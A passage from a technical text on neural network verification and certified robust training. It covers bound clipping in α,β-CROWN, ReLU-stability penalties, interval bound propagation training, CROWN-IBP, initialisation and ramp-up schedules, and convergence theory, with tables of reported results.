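On this smaller box, the inputs to both ReLUs lie in [−0.5, 2] instead of [−2, 2]. Their upper lines become 0.8a + 0.4, and adding them gives

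y ≤ 1.6x₁ + 0.8 ≤ 2.4,

which completes the proof without splitting any neuron.

Splits on ReLUs also provide constraints. If a branch turns a neuron off, the neuron's input is at most 0, so any linear lower bound on it must also be at most 0. This restricts the network's inputs. *Relaxed clipping* finds the smallest box that contains all network inputs satisfying one such constraint. To find the new limit for one input, it sets the others to the values that make the constraint easiest to satisfy, then solves for that input. With several constraints, it repeats this for each and keeps the tightest limits.

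A box still includes some inputs that violate the constraints. *Complete clipping* excludes them by optimising a neuron's linear formula over only the part of the box that satisfies the constraints. With one constraint, this reduces to maximising a piecewise-linear function of one variable, and sorting its breakpoints gives the exact answer. With several constraints, the method adjusts one such variable at a time, so the result is still sound but may not be exact. In one comparison, the method took 0.0028 seconds per round, while a commercial linear programming solver took 2.47 seconds even when limited to ten iterations.

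Zhou and colleagues added both methods to α,β-CROWN and tested them on three benchmarks that the verifier solves by splitting the input box. The lsnc benchmark contains neural network controllers, and nn4sys contains networks for use in computer systems.

| Benchmark | Subproblems without clipping | With relaxed clipping | With complete clipping | Time, relaxed | Time, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
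| lsnc | 142.3 million | 66.4 million | 5.3 million | 98 s | 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 2.6 million | 1.5 million | 150 s | 169 s |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million | 2.3 million | 2.1 million | 1,166 s | 2,846 s |

Complete clipping removed 96 percent of the subproblems on lsnc. On nn4sys it removed only slightly more than relaxed clipping and took more than twice as long, so the tighter bounds were not worth the extra time there. The tighter bounds mattered most on very hard problems. For one simulated quadrotor, complete clipping finished a stability proof in 29 hours, while neither relaxed clipping nor the original verifier finished within three days.

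The gains on image classifiers were smaller. When β-CROWN split on ReLUs, clipping raised the number of properties it verified from 119 to 126 on a CIFAR-100 benchmark and from 135 to 140 on Tiny ImageNet. Clip-and-Verify is now part of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 verification competition.

### Training networks for faster solving

Instead of tightening the bounds after training, we can train the network to have fewer unstable neurons. Xiao and colleagues did this by adding a penalty for each ReLU,

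−tanh(1 + lu),

which they call RS loss, for "ReLU stability". If l and u have the same sign, their product is positive and the penalty is close to −1. If the signs differ, the product is negative and the penalty rises towards 1.

The bounds come from interval arithmetic because training needs bounds that are quick to compute and easy to differentiate. An unstable neuron never appears stable under interval bounds, so the penalty covers every neuron that could cause branching. It also covers some stable neurons whose intervals are too wide, which restricts the network unnecessarily.

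Xiao and colleagues started with an MNIST network trained on PGD images at ε = 0.1 and added one technique at a time. They then verified each network with MIPVerify.

| Training | Unstable ReLUs | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD images only | 1,518 | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 s |
| + penalty on large weights | 505 | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22.0 s |
| + removing tiny weights | 503 | 98.99% | 89.13% | 11.7 s |
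| + removing ReLUs that rarely switch | 278 | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 s |
| + RS loss | 101 | 98.68% | 94.33% | 0.49 s |

The first row covers 100 images with a limit of one hour each, while the others cover all 10,000 test images with a limit of two minutes. This makes the first solving time hard to compare with the rest, but sparser weights and fewer ReLUs clearly accounted for much of the improvement. RS loss then made solving 13 times faster. The time the verifier spent computing bounds fell only from 9.6 to 5.0 seconds, so the total time per image fell by a factor of about three.

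The drop in accuracy was larger on CIFAR-10. At ε = 8/255, RS loss raised certified accuracy from 7.09 to 20.27 percent but lowered standard accuracy from 50.69 to 40.45 percent and accuracy under PGD from 31.28 to 26.78 percent. The network had probably become less robust, but the verifier could prove robustness for many more images within the time limit.

Tsay applies the same idea to finding the input that minimizes a network's output, which engineers sometimes do after training the network to approximate a slow simulation. The solver must find the actual minimum, whereas a robustness proof can stop once the lower bound on the margin is above zero. The input box is also larger, since it covers the function's whole domain instead of a small region around one image.

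Tsay tests several penalties that use interval bounds. One is the average width u − l over all hidden neurons. For an unstable neuron, the width is the sum of the two big-M constants, u and −l, so reducing it shrinks both. Another penalty is the smaller of u and −l, which measures how far an unstable neuron is from becoming stable. Each penalty requires one IBP pass per training step, and most training runs with these penalties took 1.4 to 2.5 times as long as ordinary training.

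A third penalty directly measures how loose the relaxation is. With the input fixed at a training example, it is the gap between the network's true output and the bound found by solving the linear program with relaxed binary variables. Using this penalty made training about 4 to 11 times slower.

One experiment was about where to open facilities such as warehouses when demand is uncertain. Tsay trained networks with five hidden layers of 25 neurons to predict the resulting costs. Without the width penalty, all 125 neurons were unstable and the optimisation took 702 seconds on average. With it, only about 19 were unstable, the time fell to 0.19 seconds, and the predictions were slightly more accurate. On a larger version of the problem, the time fell from 1,395 seconds to less than one second.

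Penalising only the relaxation gap helped less. At its weakest setting, this penalty made the gap about 100 times smaller but left all 125 neurons unstable, and solving still took 104 seconds. Combining it with the width penalty worked better. For a network with 250 hidden neurons that approximated a standard test function with five inputs, the combination reduced the solving time from more than 30 minutes to 0.52 seconds.

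RS loss did poorly in Tsay's experiments on test functions, where the deepest networks trained with it were often still unsolved after 30 minutes. Tsay suggests that its gradient may be too weak. The formula supports this explanation, because tanh is almost flat when l and u are far from zero on opposite sides. With l = −4 and u = 4, its slope is about 4 × 10⁻¹³, so the penalty has almost no effect on the weights. The penalty based on the smaller of u and −l doesn't flatten out this way.

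Short solving times can also be misleading. A strong penalty on the weights alone reduced the solving time for a facility network with three hidden layers from 18 seconds to 0.03 seconds, but made the network's prediction error about ten times higher. The network had become nearly constant, which made its minimum easy to find but useless for choosing facilities. Among networks of nearly equal accuracy, the width penalty gave a solving time of 0.10 seconds, compared with 0.54 seconds for a weaker penalty on the weights.

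## Training a network against its own interval bounds

*Certified training* computes bounds on the logit margins of each training image, turns them into a loss, and adjusts the weights to lower that loss. This loss measures whether the network is robust, whereas the penalties in the previous section reduce the number of unstable ReLUs without measuring robustness. IBP suits certified training because its bounds, like the network's ordinary output, are differentiable in the weights almost everywhere.

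### A loss that covers the whole box

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss. For an image with margins mⱼ over the wrong classes j, this loss is

ℓ = ln(1 + Σⱼ e^(−mⱼ)).

It is near zero when every margin is large, and raising any margin lowers it. Let qⱼ be IBP's lower bound on mⱼ over the box B. Every image x′ in B has margins mⱼ(x′) ≥ qⱼ, so

ℓ(x′) ≤ ln(1 + Σⱼ e^(−qⱼ)).

The right-hand side is the certified loss. It is at least as large as the true worst-case loss, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on the loss of every image in the box.

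If we bound each logit separately, qⱼ is l_y − u_j, and the certified loss is the ordinary cross-entropy computed with the lower bound for the correct class's logit and the upper bounds for all the others. Gowal and colleagues call these the worst-case logits. If we instead merge the last layer with the margins, we can use 0 as the logit for the correct class and −qⱼ for each wrong one, which gives the same formula with tighter bounds.

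Suppose the correct class has a logit in [2, 4] and two wrong classes have logits in [0, 1] and [−1, 3]. The worst-case logits are 2, 1 and 3, so the margin bounds are 1 and −1, and the certified loss is ln(1 + e⁻¹ + e¹) ≈ 1.41. If the unperturbed image has logits 3, 0.5 and 1, its ordinary loss is only 0.20. The network classifies that image correctly with a margin of 2, but IBP cannot rule out that it assigns some other image in the box to the third class.

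If training narrows the third logit's interval to [0, 1.5], the certified loss falls to 0.68. Any certified loss below ln 2 ≈ 0.69 proves robustness, because each term e^(−qⱼ) must then be below 1, so each qⱼ is positive.

The certified loss can exceed the true worst-case loss for two reasons. The margin bounds may be loose, and even exact bounds for different wrong classes may come from different input images.

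PGD training, by contrast, minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because it trains on the worst image that PGD finds in the box.

### How the gradient tightens the bounds

IBP consists of matrix products, absolute values and activation functions, which standard machine learning software can differentiate. At isolated kinks, such as a weight of exactly zero or a ReLU bound of exactly zero, the software assigns a value to the slope.

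In an affine layer, the weight Wᵢⱼ adds |Wᵢⱼ|rⱼ to the output radius, where rⱼ is the radius of the incoming interval. A wider interval can never improve the final margin bound, so the gradient through the radius either pushes the weight towards zero or leaves it unchanged. This push is stronger when rⱼ is larger. The gradient through the interval centres can push the weight in either direction.

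The running example shows what this does to a network. Give x₂ an adjustable weight w, so that

y = ReLU(x₁ + wx₂) + ReLU(x₁ − wx₂),

with both inputs in [−1, 1]. Let the correct class have the constant logit 3 and the only other class the logit y. The margin is 3 − y. With w = 1, the true maximum of y is 2, so the smallest margin is 1 and the network is robust. IBP bounds y by 4 and the margin by −1, so it cannot prove this.

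For any w, IBP bounds each hidden neuron by 1 + |w| and gives a lower bound of 1 − 2|w| on the margin. At w = 1, the certified loss is ln(1 + e¹) ≈ 1.31, and its gradient with respect to w is about 1.46. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers w to about 0.85 and raises the margin bound to about −0.71. Once w falls below 0.5, the bound is positive, which proves robustness. At w = 0, the bound equals the true minimum margin of 1.

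The true minimum is 1 for every w between 0 and 1. Changing w within this range would not reduce the loss in PGD training, because the worst-case loss stays at 0.31. The certified loss falls only because the bound becomes tighter.

At w = 0, the network computes 2 · ReLU(x₁) and no longer depends on x₂. Gowal and colleagues saw a similar effect in trained image classifiers, whose first-layer filters had very few weights far from zero. They concluded that IBP training strongly limits what a network of a given size can represent, so larger networks are often preferable.

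A network can also satisfy the bounds without classifying well. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* that a classifier is robust but very inaccurate if it gives every input the same class. With ten classes and equal, constant logits, the certified loss is ln 10 ≈ 2.30. If loose bounds make the initial loss much higher than this, training can easily reduce the loss by moving the logits toward equal, constant values.

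### DiffAI

*Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) introduced DiffAI, a system that uses abstract interpretation to train networks. DiffAI encloses the inputs around each training image in an abstract domain, propagates the enclosure through the network, and trains the network on the resulting output bounds. It offers several domains, including zonotopes and boxes, and with boxes the calculation is IBP.

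According to Zhang and colleagues, the box domain let DiffAI train much larger networks than earlier certified methods could. They list a verified error of 3.4 percent on MNIST at ε = 0.1, with a standard error (the share of unperturbed images misclassified) of 1.0 percent. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the verified error is 47.8 percent and the standard error is 38.0 percent.

These figures are hard to compare with later ones. Gowal and colleagues left the earlier figures out of their main table because DiffAI normalised its images differently, so the radii did not match. They report confirming with Mirman's group that their own results were significantly better.

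In *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*, Mirman, Singh and Vechev (2019) extended DiffAI to two much deeper image classifiers, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100. They added a small language for combining ordinary and certified losses, and layers that adjust the precision of the abstraction inside the network.

### What the 2018 IBP method changed

Early work on certified training had suggested that good results needed tighter bounds than boxes provide. Gowal and colleagues kept the boxes and changed the training. They merged the last layer with the margins and replaced DiffAI's loss, which adds ln(1 + e^(−qⱼ)) separately for each wrong class, with cross-entropy on all the margin bounds together. They also trained on a mixture,

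κ · ordinary loss + (1 − κ) · certified loss,

where κ starts at 1 and falls during training, while ε rises from zero to its target.

To measure the first two changes, they trained ten copies of each network on MNIST at ε = 0.4. For the smallest network, cross-entropy lowered the median verified error from 30.09 to 25.67 percent, and merging the last layer lowered it further to 24.94 percent. For the largest network, the two changes together lowered the median error from 18.32 to 16.33 percent. The gradual rise in ε mattered far more, since no network trained successfully without it.

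The table shows their best networks. The exact column comes from their mixed-integer solver, and the last column gives the best comparable result they cite from earlier papers.

| Dataset and ε | Standard error | Error under PGD | Verified error, IBP | Verified error, exact | Earlier best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.06% | 2.11% | 2.92% | 2.23% | 3.67% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.66% | 6.12% | 8.21% | 8.05% | 19.32% |
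| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 29.84% | 45.09% | 55.88% | 49.98% | 46.11% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.51% | 65.23% | 68.44% | 67.96% | 78.22% |

IBP improved on the earlier results in every case except CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, where the method from *Scaling Provable Adversarial Defenses* (2018), by Wong, Schmidt and colleagues, did better. That method trains networks against the convex adversarial polytope (CAP), a linear relaxation. Gowal and colleagues found that it generally worked well at small radii but deteriorated quickly at larger ones.

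The guarantees came with a large loss of accuracy. At ε = 8/255, the IBP network misclassified half of the unperturbed test images, compared with 16.66 percent for an ordinary network and 20.33 percent for one trained on PGD images. However, the solver could not prove a useful bound for either of those networks within its time limit.

### Speed and scale

Gowal and colleagues timed one pass through the MNIST training images with their smallest network. Ordinary training took 1.5 seconds, IBP took 3.5 seconds, and PGD training with seven search steps took 8.5 seconds. The method of Wong and colleagues took 2 minutes, even with random projections to speed it up, and Gowal's group could not run it on their largest network.

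They used the saved time for bigger networks and longer training. Their CIFAR-10 networks trained for 3,200 passes over the data on 32 TPU cores, which are specialised processors for machine learning. A run with 350 passes and smaller batches reached a verified error of 71.70 percent at ε = 8/255, compared with 67.96 percent for the longer run.

They also trained a network with 1.8 million hidden units on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with the images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. At ε = 1/255 its verified error was 93.87 percent, so robustness was proved for only about 6 percent of the images. This was still the first meaningful guarantee for a network on ImageNet, where a random or constant classifier would have a verified error of 99.9 percent. Without any perturbation, the network classified only 16 percent of the images correctly. A PGD-trained network classified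 48 percent correctly without perturbation and 30 percent under attack, but with no guarantee.

### How tight the bounds became

The two columns of verified error show that, on these networks trained against IBP, a single IBP pass proves nearly everything that the exact solver can prove in ten minutes per image. At ε = 8/255, IBP alone proved robustness for 31.56 percent of the test images, and the solver raised this only to 32.04 percent. The solver added even less on MNIST at ε = 0.3.

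At ε = 2/255 the difference was much larger. IBP certified 44.12 percent of the test images and the solver certified 50.02 percent. PGD found misclassified images for 45.09 percent of the test set, so at most 54.91 percent could be robust. IBP therefore failed to certify robust images making up between 5.9 and 10.8 percent of the test set.

Gowal and colleagues also tracked the bounds during training on a toy problem with 13 points in the plane. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons and sampled the region around one point densely to trace the set of outputs. The IBP box was far larger than this set at first, but shrank around it as training went on.

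### Reproducing the CIFAR-10 result

Zhang and colleagues repeated these experiments with the same code and network designs. Their MNIST results were close to the published ones, with an IBP verified error of 8.47 percent at ε = 0.3, compared with the published 8.21 percent. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, they could not reach the published 68.44 percent using the method as the paper describes it.

Zhang and colleagues learned from Gowal's group that the published network had been trained with an additional PGD loss, and they report this correction in a footnote. Without that loss, the verified error was 73.52 percent with IBP bounds and 72.91 percent with the exact solver. Gowal and his co-author Robert Stanforth also worked on the paper by Zhang and colleagues.

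The correction removes most of IBP's lead over its closest competitor at this radius. *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* (2018) had reported a verified error of 73.33 percent, though at a slightly smaller radius of 7.65/255. But even without the PGD loss, the solver improved on IBP by only 0.61 points, so the bounds were still tight.

Better settings recovered part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues lowered the IBP verified error to 72.68 percent by using a smaller batch size and reducing the learning rate later. Letting κ fall to 0 instead of 0.5 lowered it to 70.81 percent but raised the standard error from 49.01 to 58.43 percent.

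### CROWN-IBP

A network with random starting weights has very loose IBP bounds, so the certified loss does little to guide early training. For this stage, Zhang and colleagues added the tighter bounds of CROWN-IBP, their variant of CROWN that uses IBP to bound the hidden neurons.

The forward IBP pass gives one lower bound on each margin. CROWN's backward pass starts from the margins and uses IBP's hidden-layer bounds to compute a second.

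The training loss uses a weighted average of the two,

q = (1 − β) · q_IBP + β · q_CROWN-IBP,

with β between 0 and 1. Both are sound lower bounds, so their average is too. In the example above with w = 1, IBP bounds the margin by −1 and the backward pass by 0. With β = 0.5, the combined bound is −0.5.

Zhang and colleagues usually started with β = 1 and lowered it to 0 as ε rose, so by the end the network trained on IBP bounds alone. They found that CROWN-IBP bounds were much tighter than IBP bounds early in training, but the average difference shrank almost to zero as the network adapted to IBP.

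The table compares verified errors for the largest network design. Each figure is the best of three schedules for κ.

| Dataset and ε | IBP training | CROWN-IBP training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.75% | 2.24% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.47% | 7.02% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 14.80% | 12.06% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.19% | 46.03% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 70.81% | 66.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 78.12% | 76.80% |

Part of the gain at ε = 2/255 comes from using different verifiers. At that radius, Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 throughout and verified their network with CROWN-IBP bounds, but they verified the IBP-trained network with plain IBP. The exact solver had already lowered the verified error of an IBP-trained network to 49.98 percent, so a fairer estimate of the gain is about 4 points instead of 9.

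CROWN-IBP also improved the balance between accuracy and robustness. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, networks with a verified error of 70 percent had a standard error of roughly 55 percent with IBP and about 45 percent with CROWN-IBP. Training also failed less often with CROWN-IBP. Among eight medium-sized networks trained with one κ schedule, the worst verified error was 97.93 percent with IBP and 76.66 percent with CROWN-IBP.

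Both methods could overfit at small radii. One MNIST network trained with CROWN-IBP at ε = 0.1 had a verified error of 0.01 percent on its training images and 5.63 percent on the test images. Adding a small penalty on the absolute values of the weights raised the verified training error to 0.98 percent and lowered the verified test error to 3.60 percent. Training at a larger radius than the one used for testing has a similar benefit, and Gowal and colleagues did this for their MNIST results.

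### The cost of the backward pass

Zhang and colleagues found that training with CROWN-IBP took 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as with IBP. With ten classes, the backward pass could make training up to about ten times slower, but it runs only while ε is rising and makes better use of the GPU. Training their largest CIFAR-10 network on four GPUs took about 11 hours with IBP and 25 hours with CROWN-IBP. Training one MNIST network on a single GPU took 17 minutes with IBP, 61 minutes with CROWN-IBP and 45 hours with CAP.

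The backward pass takes more computation as the number of classes grows, because it computes a separate formula for every margin. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it would take about as much as 1,000 forward passes. Xu, Shi and colleagues addressed this with *loss fusion* in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020). They treat the loss as the network's last layer and bound it directly, so the backward pass starts from only one output.

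Because the logarithm is increasing, it is enough to bound the sum of the terms e^(−mⱼ) from above. Each term is a convex function of its margin, so between the margin's lower and upper bounds it lies on or below the straight line joining its values at the two ends. For a margin in [−1, 1], that line is about 1.54 − 1.18m. Adding the lines for all the wrong classes gives a linear function of the last hidden layer, and the backward pass carries only this function to the input, however many classes there are.

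## Keeping interval-based training stable

Loss fusion reduced the computation in each training step, but training still took many steps. Xu and colleagues used it to train a CIFAR-10 network, which needed 2,000 epochs, or passes over the training images. The *ramp-up*, in which ε rises from zero to its target, lasted 900 epochs. Certified training needs this long ramp-up because it often fails when it starts at the full radius from random weights. Zhang and colleagues report that training on IBP bounds alone frequently diverges.

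### Why the first boxes are so wide

Suppose each neuron in a layer has n inputs, and the starting weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The absolute value of each weight averages σ√(2/π). The affine rule sums these absolute values, so the layer multiplies the average radius by nσ√(2/π).

The ReLU before the layer halves the average radius. Random weights make an interval centred at −c as likely as one centred at c. For example, ReLU turns [−1, 3] into [0, 3] and the mirror image [−3, 1] into [0, 1]. The output widths are 3 and 1, so they average 2, half the original width of 4. The same holds for every such pair, so a ReLU and the affine layer after it multiply the average radius by

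(n/2) · σ√(2/π) = nσ/√(2π).

He initialisation, a standard choice for ReLU networks, sets σ = √(2/n), which keeps the typical size of the activations constant from layer to layer. The radius, however, grows by a factor of √(n/π) per layer, or about 18 for n = 1,000, because every term adds to a neuron's radius, even though positive and negative terms largely cancel in its value.

In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) measured this growth factor for several initialisations, using the layer sizes of the seven-layer network CNN7.

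| Inputs per neuron | PyTorch default | Orthogonal | He (Gaussian) | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 1.30 | 2.09 | 2.93 | 1.01 |
| 576 | 6.00 | 9.58 | 13.54 | 1.00 |
| 1,152 | 8.48 | 13.54 | 19.15 | 1.00 |
| 32,768 | 45.25 | 72.22 | 102.13 | 1.00 |

Multiplying the default factors for CNN7's six hidden layers gives about 150,000. The actual growth is twice that, because no ReLU halves the input box before the first layer.

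With boxes this wide, the certified loss provides almost no signal for learning to classify. Suppose a two-class network has a margin of 1 at the centre of the box and an IBP radius of 1,000. The margin bound is then −999, and the certified loss is about 999. Doubling the margin at the centre lowers the loss by only 1, while shrinking the last layer's weights by 1 percent lowers it by about 10, whichever class is correct. Gradient descent therefore mostly shrinks the weights, which can leave a network that gives every image the same scores.

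### Smaller starting weights

Setting σ = √(2π)/n, which Shi and colleagues call IBP initialisation, makes the growth factor exactly 1. For n = 1,000, σ is about 0.0025, compared with 0.045 for He initialisation. In a residual network, adding two branches doubles the interval width, so they suggest halving the weights that follow each addition.

This initialisation keeps the box from growing but doesn't change its tightness τ. With n = 1,000, the smaller weights also shrink the typical size of the unperturbed activations by a factor of about 18 at every layer, so different images soon produce nearly the same values. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this can harm early training, when ε is small and the task is close to ordinary classification.

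### Raising ε and lowering κ

A ramp-up avoids wide boxes by starting with a tiny input box. At ε = 0 the certified loss equals the ordinary loss, and for very small ε the output radius grows in proportion to ε. The network can learn to classify first and tighten its bounds gradually as ε rises. Boxes grow so much between input and output that ε has to stay very small at the start. Shi and colleagues raise it exponentially for the first quarter of the ramp-up and linearly after that.

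Gowal and colleagues found the ramp-up necessary, while their other changes, using cross-entropy and merging the last layer, only improved the results. They also lower κ, the weight on the ordinary loss, from 1 to 0.5, a final value that worked well on all four of their main datasets.

The schedule for κ matters less than the one for ε if the ramp-up is long. Zhang and colleagues compared lowering κ from 1 to 0 with keeping it at 0 throughout, which removes the ordinary loss. For their largest IBP-trained network on MNIST at ε = 0.3, keeping κ at 0 raised verified error from 8.73 to 9.76 percent and standard error from 2.74 to 3.45 percent. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, verified error rose only from 70.81 to 71.22 percent. At ε = 16/255, it fell slightly, from 78.91 to 78.12 percent.

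The ordinary loss mattered more when ramp-ups were short. Zhang and colleagues trained a range of small and medium-sized networks with ramp-ups of 10 to 60 epochs on MNIST and 30 to 120 epochs on CIFAR-10. With a short ramp-up and no ordinary loss (κ = 0), IBP did not converge reliably on all of them. A setting that works for one network may therefore fail for another of similar size.

### Neurons that switch off

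Shi and colleagues identified a second problem, which develops during training. If a ReLU is off throughout the box, its output interval is [0, 0], so it adds nothing to the radius of later layers, while a ReLU that is on throughout the box passes its whole interval forward. Training can therefore narrow the bounds by turning neurons off, especially when the ramp-up is short. A neuron that is off for every image contributes nothing to classification and receives no gradient that could switch it back on.

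Batch normalisation reduces this imbalance. Subtracting each neuron's average moves the intervals closer to zero, so fewer lie entirely below it. Rescaling counteracts the shrinking signal from small starting weights. Shi and colleagues compute the averages and scales from unperturbed images and apply them to both ends of each interval. Earlier certified networks often used batch normalisation after only some layers. One version of CNN7, for example, had it after the convolutions but not after the hidden fully connected layer.

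Shi and colleagues also tested the subtraction and the rescaling separately, training CNN7 for 160 epochs on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

| Normalisation | Always on | Always off | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.37% | 90.57% | 69.91% |
| Subtraction only | 13.48% | 84.73% | 68.07% |
| Rescaling only | 16.94% | 80.40% | 67.78% |
| Both | 21.30% | 75.90% | 65.58% |

Rescaling can also widen the box again when the starting weights are small. In CNN7, IBP initialisation still made the last layer's box about 100 times narrower than with the default weights in the first epoch. A few epochs later, it was only about two times narrower.

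### Two penalties during the ramp-up

IBP initialisation controls the box only at the start, so Shi and colleagues add two penalties to the loss. The first limits the average interval width wᵢ at each hidden layer i, compared with the average width w₀ of the input box. Up to a constant factor, the penalty for a layer is

max(0, 0.5 − w₀/wᵢ).

The penalty is zero until the layer's intervals are twice as wide as the input intervals. At ten times the input width it is 0.4, and it never exceeds 0.5. Its slope is inversely proportional to the square of the layer's interval width wᵢ, so it is almost flat when the intervals are already very wide. This suggests why the penalty benefits from a good initialisation.

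The second penalty balances the neurons that are always on against those that are always off. For each layer, it adds up the interval centres in each group and divides the smaller total by the larger, ignoring signs. If the centres of the "on" neurons add up to 10 and those of the "off" neurons to −40, the ratio is 0.25. The penalty applies when this ratio is below 0.5. It also compares each group's contribution to the variance of the centres in the same way, which makes it harder for a few neurons with very large values to satisfy the penalty.

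Both penalties fade out as ε reaches its target, and training then continues on the certified loss alone. The method has no separate ordinary loss, so κ is effectively 0 throughout. Zhang and colleagues found this setting unreliable in their experiments.

### What each change contributed

The next table shows average verified errors over five runs of CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The ramp-up took 20 epochs in the 70-epoch schedule and 80 in the 160-epoch schedule. Standard deviations between runs were 0.1 to 0.5 points.

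| Training | 70 epochs | 160 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| IBP without batch normalisation | 70.18% | 69.43% |
| Batch normalisation after convolutions only | 71.12% | 69.21% |
| Batch normalisation after every hidden layer | 69.88% | 67.01% |
| + IBP initialisation | 69.60% | 67.63% |
| + IBP initialisation and width penalty | 68.96% | 66.74% |
| + IBP initialisation and balance penalty | 69.38% | 66.46% |
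| + both penalties, default initialisation | 69.29% | 66.34% |
| + both penalties and IBP initialisation | 68.81% | 65.58% |

In the longer runs, batch normalisation accounted for 2.4 of the 3.9 points of improvement, but in the shorter runs for only 0.3 of 1.4. IBP initialisation had no clear benefit by itself but helped when combined with the penalties. Shi and colleagues found it more useful in a deeper network on Tiny ImageNet, where the bounds explode more severely.

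The best of the five 160-epoch runs reached a verified error of 65.03 percent. CROWN-IBP had reached 66.94 percent after 3,200 epochs, and 66.62 percent after 2,000 epochs with loss fusion. Training with all the changes took an estimated 2.6 hours on one GPU, whereas the 2,000-epoch run took 14.5 hours on four. The penalties and the bounds they require added about 9 percent to the training time of plain IBP.

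On Tiny ImageNet at ε = 1/255, the method reached a verified error of 82.36 percent after 80 epochs, compared with an earlier best of 84.14 percent after 800 epochs. But plain IBP with full batch normalisation reached 82.84 percent on the same schedule, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the new initialisation or the penalties.

CROWN-IBP benefits less from these changes. Without loss fusion, full batch normalisation lowered its verified error on CIFAR-10 from 68.02 to 66.93 percent, but the initialisation and penalties made no significant difference. Its bounds are already tighter early in training, and they favour inactive neurons less. At ε = 2/255, a version of CROWN-IBP that kept its linear relaxation to the end of training had a verified error of 43.61 percent, compared with 47.15 percent for Shi and colleagues' improved IBP.

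### What theory says about convergence

Two members of the same group later led a study of whether IBP training can be guaranteed to succeed. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, analysed a two-class network with one hidden layer of m ReLUs,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ ReLU(wᵣ · x).

Each output weight aᵣ is set randomly to 1 or −1 and stays fixed. The hidden weights wᵣ are initially drawn from a standard Gaussian and follow gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The proof also assumes that no two training images can become multiples of each other within their boxes.

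By the theorem, if ε is small enough and m is large enough, training reaches zero certified error on the training images with high probability, meaning that IBP proves every one of them robust. The theorem does not cover test images.

The proof tracks how changing the weights to raise one image's margin bound affects the other images' bounds. At the start, these effects differ enough that training can raise all the bounds together, and the certified loss falls exponentially. This continues while the hidden weights stay close enough to their starting values that few ReLU bounds change sign. Each neuron moves more slowly in a wider network, so this period grows in proportion to √m.

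In ordinary training, the time needed does not grow with m, so a wide enough network always succeeds. IBP training differs because the radii of all m hidden neurons add up without cancelling. After division by √m, they contribute a term proportional to ε√m to the starting loss. The time needed then also grows with √m, and extra width helps only if ε is below a limit of the form

C · δ²λ₀²/(d^2.5 N⁴).

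Here C is a constant, δ is the allowed probability of failure, d is the number of inputs, N is the number of training images, and λ₀ measures how different the images' effects on the weights are at the start of training. The published theorem has N³ in this limit, but the inequalities in the proof give N⁴. For 10,000 MNIST images, d^2.5 N⁴ is about 1.7 × 10²³, so the guarantee covers only radii far smaller than one grey level.

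Wang and colleagues also trained such networks to tell the digits 2 and 5 apart, keeping ε fixed. At ε = 0.04, the certified training error stayed far from zero even with 80,000 hidden neurons. At larger radii it was close to 50 percent, no better than guessing. These results agree with the theorem but don't follow from it, because it doesn't prove that training fails when its conditions for success aren't met. Deeper networks trained with a gradually increasing ε handle much larger radii on MNIST, but the theory doesn't cover deeper networks or a changing ε.

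### Recognising a failed run

A few measurements during training can distinguish these problems. In the table, K is the number of classes, so ln K is the loss when all logits are equal.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, intervals widen several times over at each layer, and the certified loss is far above ln K | Exploding bounds | IBP initialisation; start at ε = 0 |
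| As ε rises, the loss settles near ln K and the error near that of guessing | The network gives every image the same scores | Longer ramp-up; ordinary loss or CROWN-IBP bounds early on |
| The same settings work for some networks but not others | Ramp-up too short | Longer ramp-up; start with κ = 1 |
| Intervals are narrow, but standard error is high and nearly all neurons are always off | Imbalanced ReLUs | Batch normalisation after every hidden layer; balance penalty |
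| The width penalty falls, but all activations shrink with it | The network is scaling down its outputs | Batch normalisation after every hidden layer |

A large share of "off" neurons does not by itself show that training has failed, since they made up 76 percent of the neurons in the best configuration that Shi and colleagues tested. Verified error can also rise as ε increases, even when training is going well, because the network has to withstand larger perturbations. Measuring the error at a fixed ε shows whether the network itself is getting worse.

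## Why looser bounds train more robust networks

In experiments, IBP training has often beaten training on tighter bounds. This is surprising because a tighter bound is closer to the true worst-case loss, so a network should have to sacrifice less accuracy to make it small. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) tries to explain this result.

### One network, five kinds of bounds

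Jovanović and colleagues trained the same networks with five kinds of bounds and certified each network with the bounds it was trained on. Besides IBP and CROWN, they used:

- hBox, which resembles ReluVal's symbolic intervals but puts a box around every unstable neuron.
- DeepZ, a zonotope method that encloses each unstable ReLU between the same parallel lines as CAP.
- CROWN-IBP with β fixed at 1, so that training never switches to plain IBP bounds.

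To compare precision, they took a conventionally trained MNIST network, plotted certified accuracy against ε for each method, and measured the area under each curve. A larger area means tighter bounds on that network. The other columns show certified accuracy after certified training, at ε = 0.3 for MNIST and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and 8/255 for SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10.

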